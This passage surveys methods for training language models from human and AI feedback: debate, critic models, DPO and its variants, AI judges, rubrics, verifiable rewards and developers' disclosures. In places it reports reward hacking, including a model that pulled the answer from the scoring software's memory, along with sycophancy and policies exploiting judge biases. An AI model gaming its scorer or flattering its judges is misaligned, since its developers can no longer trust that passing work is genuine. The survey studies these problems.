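Where the information does exist, AI systems might help the judge find it. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike et al., 2018) proposes a method called *recursive reward modelling*. People first train helpers on tasks they can judge unaided. They then use those helpers to judge a harder task and train an agent on it, and that agent can help them judge still harder tasks. For example, a person judging a novel might use one helper to check the plot for contradictions and another to summarise how each character develops. The proposal assumes that evaluating work is easier than producing it, and that people can break a difficult evaluation into easier ones. The paper sets out a research programme and doesn't test the full procedure.

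Researchers have tested simpler ways to help the judge. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI used RLHF to train a model to critique code. On code with naturally occurring errors, reviewers preferred the model's critiques to human ones 63 percent of the time. The model also invented bugs, which could mislead a judge into rejecting good code. People working with the model caught about as many bugs as the model alone and reported fewer invented ones.

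In *debate*, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides who is right. Each debater has a reason to expose the other's mistakes, so the judge doesn't have to find them alone. Akbir Khan and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, also from 2024, using the same collection of passages that Wen and colleagues used. The judges could not read the passage, but a program showed them which of the debaters' quotations came from it. Human judges chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without a debate.

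This contrasts sharply with the judges whom a single model misled with invented quotations. The two experiments used different models and rules, so the difference doesn't measure how much debate helps. However, verified quotations do block one of the tricks that worked on those judges. A debater can still quote selectively, and the judge then has to rely on the opponent to supply the missing context.

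The main objection to all these methods is that the helper may share the judge's errors. If a judge accepts 40 percent of wrong answers, a helper that catches half of those lowers the rate to 20 percent, but one that catches only mistakes the judge would have noticed anyway leaves it at 40 percent. Training then makes matters worse because it favours the errors that both miss. Training a critic on human approval also rewards critiques that merely look right, and recursive reward modelling could pass such a fault from one generation of helpers to the next.

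Sharma and colleagues put a request for truthful answers at the start of the conversations that Claude 2's reward model scored. This made the reward model better at picking out truthful answers, so it contained useful information that its ordinary scores didn't reflect. It still did much worse than an ideal judge who always preferred the truth. For the hardest misconceptions, choosing the best of 4,096 answers with the ordinary reward model produced a sycophantic answer about 75 percent of the time, compared with about 25 percent for the ideal judge. These were the misconceptions that Claude 2 itself rated most likely to be true, so a helper built from the same model would probably have struggled with them too.

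Wen and colleagues point out that few studies of assistance for human reviewers use subtle, misleading errors, and they call for tests on the kind their own training produced. A critic that finds ordinary bugs may miss those in code written by a model that has learned to pass a reviewer's tests.

Lang and colleagues also suggest having the judge ask the agent what happened out of view. The agent that installed CUDA had access to the error message, so an honest answer would have been enough. But a judge who can't check the answer can't reliably reward honesty, and getting a model to reveal what it knows in such cases remains unsolved.

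## Replacing the reward model or the human judge

In the method described so far, people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning trains the policy on the reward model's scores. Developers have found ways to drop each of these parts, but the resulting methods still depend on human judgement at some stage.

| Alternative | What it removes | Where human judgement still enters |
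|---|---|---|
| Direct preference optimisation | the separate reward model and, in its basic form, reinforcement learning | the comparisons |
| AI judge | the person who answers each comparison | the principles the judge applies, and any human data used to train it |
| Checkable reward | the judge and the reward model | the choice of tasks, and the reference answers or tests |

### Direct preference optimisation

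Reinforcement learning with PPO is cumbersome for a language model. Besides the policy, it needs a reference policy, a reward model and usually another network that estimates future reward, and the policy has to write new answers throughout training. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) showed how to train the policy directly on the comparisons instead. The method, DPO, relies on the KL-penalised objective having a known solution.

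For a prompt x and a reward function r, define the policy

π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the sum of π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. In terms of π*, the objective becomes

expected reward − β × KL(π, π_ref) = β × ln Z(x) − β × KL(π, π*)

Z(x) doesn't depend on the policy π, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best policy is π*.

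Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, because it is a sum over every possible text. But taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the best policy:

r(x, y) = β × ln(π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)) + β × ln Z(x)

The Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between two answers' rewards. Both answers have the same prompt, so the term with Z(x) cancels. If y_w is the answer the judge preferred and y_l the one the judge rejected, the difference is

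d = β × ln(π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)) − β × ln(π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x))

with the policy in training, π, in place of the unknown π*. The loss for one comparison is then the same as for a reward model:

loss = −ln(1 / (1 + exp(−d)))

The cannonball example shows that the policy contains the reward. The scores were 1 for answer A and 2 for answer B, and with β = 0.5 the best policy raised B's share from 10 to 45 percent and lowered A's from 90 to 55. The term for B, 0.5 × ln(0.45/0.1), is about 0.75, and the term for A, 0.5 × ln(0.55/0.9), is about −0.25. The terms differ by 1, the same as the difference between the scores.

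Each update makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one. As in training a reward model, the update is smaller the more strongly the policy's implied rewards already favour the preferred answer. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the language model could degenerate. In their experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of text better than PPO and did at least as well in summarisation and single-turn dialogue.

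DPO still assumes that judges follow the Bradley-Terry model, and it creates problems of its own. The loss depends only on how the two answers' probabilities change relative to each other. If training halves the probability of the preferred answer and cuts that of the rejected one to a tenth, d rises by β × ln 5 and the loss falls, although the preferred answer has become rarer. The lost probability goes to answers that nobody compared. In their survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, Raheja and Pochhi (2026) call this *likelihood displacement* and attribute it to the limits of fixed data. They also point out that DPO enforces the KL constraint only at the exact solution, not during training. If each pair has only one judgment, the loss keeps falling as d grows, so the policy can move far from the reference policy whatever β is.

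Researchers have proposed many variants of DPO. IPO aims for a fixed difference between the two answers instead of an ever larger one. KTO needs only a "good" or "bad" label for each answer, and SimPO drops the reference policy and adjusts for length. But *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) tested 20 variants under identical conditions and found none that outperformed DPO. The ranking of training methods also changed between models with 3 billion and 7 billion parameters, so results at one size are weak evidence of how methods will rank at another.

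### Fixed comparisons or fresh answers

In its basic form, DPO is *offline*, meaning it trains on a fixed set of comparisons. In *online* or *iterative* DPO, the current policy writes new answers, and training continues on pairs of them. In most studies a frozen reward model ranks these answers, so this step adds no new human judgements. In the Atari experiments, by contrast, online feedback meant new human judgements.

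*Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation* (Zhang, Zhou and Cai, 2026) is the newest controlled comparison. A "gold" reward model labelled the original pairs of answers and later judged the results. For iterative DPO, the researchers fitted a second reward model to the same labelled pairs. In each of three rounds, the policy wrote several answers per prompt and then trained on the two that this second model rated best and worst. The researchers also tried a compromise called DP3O, which keeps the original answers but trains the policy partly on the second model's predicted probabilities instead of only on which answer won. The table shows average win rates for a 2.8-billion-parameter policy, including tests in which the researchers reversed some labels.

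| Method | No labels reversed | 30% reversed | 45% reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline DPO | 63.3% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| DP3O | 68.0% | 59.6% | 39.9% |
| Iterative DPO, after three rounds | 72.7% | 54.4% | 11.3% |

Zhang and colleagues attribute much of iterative DPO's advantage to its separate reward model, which predicted the gold model's preferences more accurately than the DPO policy did, possibly because a policy can memorise more. When both were trained on randomly reversed labels, the policy learned them all, while the reward model's accuracy stayed at chance. DP3O, which uses the reward model but no fresh answers, closed about half of the gap between offline and iterative DPO. The fresh answers may account for the rest. Iterative DPO took 2.7 hours to train, compared with 0.9 for offline DPO and 1.6 for DP3O.

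With 45 percent of labels reversed, the comparisons contained almost no information, and iterative DPO got worse with each round. The reward model chose the best and worst of several answers but could hardly distinguish between them, and each round trained the policy on its mistakes. This case is extreme, but it shows that fresh answers help only if they are ranked well. No people took part, and the gold model's preferences followed the Bradley-Terry formula that the reward model assumed.

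*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) also supports using a separate reward model when data are scarce. With 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons of which answer was better or safer, the reward model began to outperform DPO's implied rewards as the number of comparisons fell.

It is puzzling that a reward model helps at all, since it is trained only on comparisons that DPO could use directly. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that under ideal conditions, training with a reward model and using DPO directly produce the same policy, provided that the reward model and the policy can represent the same reward functions. But when they trained models to summarise Reddit posts, online DPO clearly beat offline DPO with the same starting model, comparisons and training settings.

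Swamy and colleagues tested several explanations for the gap. Nearly tripling the number of prompts hardly changed the result, which counts against the idea that the extra answers simply made the policy easier to train. Keeping closer to the reference policy couldn't explain the gap either, because both versions used the same constraint. They favour the explanation that judging a summary is simpler than writing one. In a maze, for example, a reward model only has to recognise paths that reach the exit without crossing a wall, whereas a policy has to choose the right direction at every junction. A simple reward function can be learned from fewer comparisons, and training on it narrows the search to policies that score well on it. Consistent with this, a reward model much smaller than the policy was nearly as good at choosing the best of several summaries as one the same size as the policy.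 They present this explanation as the one with the least evidence against it, not as proven.

Another explanation concerns *coverage*, the range of answers that the data include. Offline DPO gets no signal about answers outside its data, even if training makes them more common. When the policy generates its own answers for scoring, those answers will appear and receive scores. Raheja and Pochhi describe a theorem by other researchers showing that offline methods need data that cover the answers of every possible policy, while online methods need data that cover only those of the best one. However, a frozen reward model may still misjudge unfamiliar answers.

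Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, tested how recent the answers used in training need to be by varying how often the model writing them received the latest weights. They trained Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 either on mathematics problems with known answers or on users' requests, with a reward model scoring the responses. They also tested GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples a group of answers to each prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average.

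| Training | Accuracy on mathematics (Math500) | Win rate on users' requests (AlpacaEval) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 32.0% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 39.4% |
| DPO, new weights every 10 steps | 57.2% | 61.1% |
| DPO, new weights every step | 58.7% | 62.8% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 59.1% |

Occasional updates were nearly as good as constant ones, and they let a developer generate many answers in parallel. However, the win rates are based on GPT-4o's judgments, not people's. The reward model also tended to give longer answers higher scores, so Lanchantin and colleagues adjusted for length when choosing which version of each model to keep.

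*Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) points out that online preference training is limited to the answers the model produces. If the model never writes a good answer to a prompt, ranking its fresh attempts won't provide one.

### AI judges

A different way to save human effort is to have a language model make the comparisons. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Constitutional AI* (2022), which replaced human judgements of harmlessness with a short list of written principles. Training had two stages:

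1. **Critique and revision.** A model that people had already trained to be helpful answered prompts designed to provoke harmful responses. It then criticised its own answer in the light of one of the principles and rewrote it. After several rounds, the researchers fine-tuned a model on the revised answers.
2. **AI feedback.** The new model wrote two answers to each prompt, and another model chose the better one according to a randomly selected principle. The researchers fitted a reward model to these choices and used it for reinforcement learning.

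The researchers recorded the AI judge's choice as a probability, so a 60 percent preference counted for less than a 95 percent one. Asking the judge to reason step by step before choosing made it overconfident, and limiting those probabilities to between 40 and 60 percent gave better results. The reward model learned from about 183,000 AI comparisons on harmlessness and 135,000 human comparisons on helpfulness, so people still supplied much of the data as well as the principles. Some models trained for too long became harsh, or added the same reassuring phrases to most of their answers.

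Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google compared AI feedback with human feedback in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). Human evaluators preferred summaries from a model trained on AI feedback to those of the supervised model 71 percent of the time, compared with 73 percent for a model trained on human feedback. Their AI judge agreed with human choices on about 78 percent of pairs, roughly as often as the human judges of the 2020 summarisation study agreed with the researchers.

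In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), Zheng, Chiang and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with human experts on 85 percent of pairs without ties, while the experts agreed with each other on 81 percent. But GPT-4 gave the same verdict only about 65 percent of the time when the two answers swapped places. When the researchers padded answers by repeating a list in different words, GPT-4 preferred the padded version in 9 percent of cases, while GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude did so in 91 percent. Some models also seemed to favour their own answers, but the data were too limited to settle this.

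Newer judges may do better on these tests, but a policy can exploit any consistent bias that remains, as it can with human judges. Developers can cancel a judge's preference for the first answer by asking it twice and swapping the answers the second time, but a preference for confident or familiar-sounding text is harder to cancel.

Using a language model as the judge is attractive mainly because it costs less than paying people, especially when the behaviour takes a long time to read. *OffSeeker* (2026) describes an agent that carries out research tasks over many steps. A language model scored several attempts at each task for logical consistency, factual correctness and overall quality. A program then paired each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst, producing about 21,000 pairs for DPO. People chose the scoring criteria but did not compare the attempts.

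### Rubrics and reward models that reason

A *generative reward model* is a language model that writes out an assessment before giving a score or a verdict. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025), by researchers from DeepSeek and Tsinghua University, describes one that writes its own criteria for each question, criticises the answers against them, and then scores each answer. The researchers trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its scores matched the recorded preferences, so those preferences remain the standard of correctness. The model can also assess the same answers several times and combine the scores, which takes more computing but makes the result more reliable.

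A *rubric* sets the grading criteria in advance. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives each prompt its own list of weighted criteria, and a language model checks which of them an answer meets. Suppose someone asks whether they can take ibuprofen with a blood thinner. The rubric might give 5 points for warning about bleeding, 3 for advising the person to ask a doctor or pharmacist, and 2 for plain language. A plainly written answer that gives the warning but not the advice gets 7 of 10 points, or a reward of 0.7.

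Rubrics break a vague judgement into questions that are easier to answer, as the separate criteria did for the robot that moved toast. They also show why an answer received its score. But like any hand-written reward, a rubric covers only what its writer thought of. An answer that makes a false claim about dosage can still get full marks if no criterion mentions such claims.

Rubrics can take a lot of expert work. For *HealthBench* (2025), an OpenAI test of answers to medical questions, 262 physicians helped write 48,562 criteria for 5,000 conversations. Language models can also write rubrics, and Gunjal and colleagues had them do so using reference answers. However, a rubric written by a model may share the model's blind spots.

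Developers can also instruct a reward model by example. *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models* (Hong, Tang and Wang, 2026) describes a model that reads a few comparisons before scoring and adapts to the preferences they show, without further training. More comparisons raised its accuracy on a standard test from 60.5 to 70.8 percent.

### Rewards that a program can check

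Some tasks don't need a judge for each answer. A program can check an answer to a mathematics problem against a known solution, or run tests on a piece of code. Developers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a report by the Chinese developer DeepSeek, made the approach widely known. The researchers applied GRPO to a pretrained model without first training it on human demonstrations. They rewarded correct final answers and outputs that followed the required format. If two of eight answers to a problem are correct and a correct answer earns 1, the average reward is 0.25, so the correct answers get an advantage of +0.75 and the others −0.25. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. On a mathematics competition for American high-school students, the model's accuracy rose from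 15.6 percent to more than 70 percent.

DeepSeek avoided neural reward models at this stage because it expected the policy to exploit them. But the resulting model wrote text that was hard to read and sometimes switched languages in the middle of its reasoning. Checking only the final answer doesn't detect these faults. DeepSeek therefore also trained the final version, R1, on demonstrations and with a reward for keeping to one language, and later with reward models for helpfulness and harmlessness. The helpfulness reward model was trained on comparisons labelled by an earlier DeepSeek model. The researchers used the preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of 1,700 steps in the final stage, because training with them for longer led to reward hacking.

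Even simple checks require decisions. Lanchantin and colleagues used a program that treats 2/4, 1/2 and 0.5 as the same answer. They left out multiple-choice questions because a model can guess the option without solving the problem. They also left out proofs because matching a final answer doesn't show whether a proof is valid. A program can check a proof written in a formal language, but somebody has to make sure that the formal statement matches the original problem.

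For many everyday requests, a program can check only part of the answer. In an example that Liu and colleagues give from a set of human comparisons, a user asks who the president of South Africa is. One model names Jacob Zuma, while the preferred answer names Cyril Ramaphosa and advises the user to check a recent source. A program with an up-to-date list could check the name, but not whether the advice is useful or just padding. For an essay, a joke or advice about a difficult conversation, there may be no reference answer.

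Success on checkable tasks also doesn't guarantee success on other tasks. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained a model only on mathematics, its win rate on users' requests rose from 32.0 to just 36.2 percent. Training only on users' requests lowered accuracy on mathematics from 47.4 to 35.0 percent. A model trained on both reached 57.3 percent in mathematics and 65.6 percent on users' requests, so a developer who wants both abilities has good reason to use both kinds of reward.

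A right-or-wrong check isn't always the best training signal, even when one is available. Hong and colleagues report that training on their reward model produced mathematics accuracy more than 2.5 percentage points higher than training on the check did. Agents exploit automatic scorers too. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the evaluation organisation METR describes a model that was asked to write a fast program and instead retrieved the correct answer from the scoring software's memory.

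### What developers disclose

Technical reports from late 2025 and early 2026 show developers combining these methods. The most detailed reports are usually those for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Examples include *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), *Olmo 3* (2025) from the Allen Institute for AI, Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and *Kimi K2.5* (2026) from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

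| Model | Human comparisons | AI judges | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | role not specified | score general answers with a rubric for each prompt | reasoning and agent tasks |
| Olmo 3 Think | not used to label its DPO pairs | score chat answers | mathematics, code and precise instructions |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | help train a generative reward model | that reward model compares answers | tasks with checkable results |
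| Kimi K2.5 | role not specified | generative reward models score general tasks | reasoning and agent tasks |

The Olmo 3 researchers built preference pairs for DPO without asking anyone to compare answers. They had a large model and a much smaller one respond to the same prompt, and recorded the large model's response as the better one. This works if the large model is usually better, but it will also teach any habit that the large model has and the small one lacks. Nvidia still used human comparisons, but to train the model that judges the policy's answers.

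Companies with closed models disclose less. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) mentions reinforcement learning from human and AI feedback but gives no figures for either. *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) explains that Claude uses a long document written by Anthropic to produce training data, including rankings of possible responses. This extends the 2022 idea, in which people set out the values and a model applies them to individual cases.

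Google's *Gemini 2.5* report (2025) mentions both checkable rewards and generative reward models but doesn't state how much of the training relied on each. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) says the models learned to reason through reinforcement learning but doesn't break down the sources of the reward. It also says that, after the trouble with GPT-4o, OpenAI scored answers to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward in training. OpenAI did not disclose whether people or a model assigned the scores.
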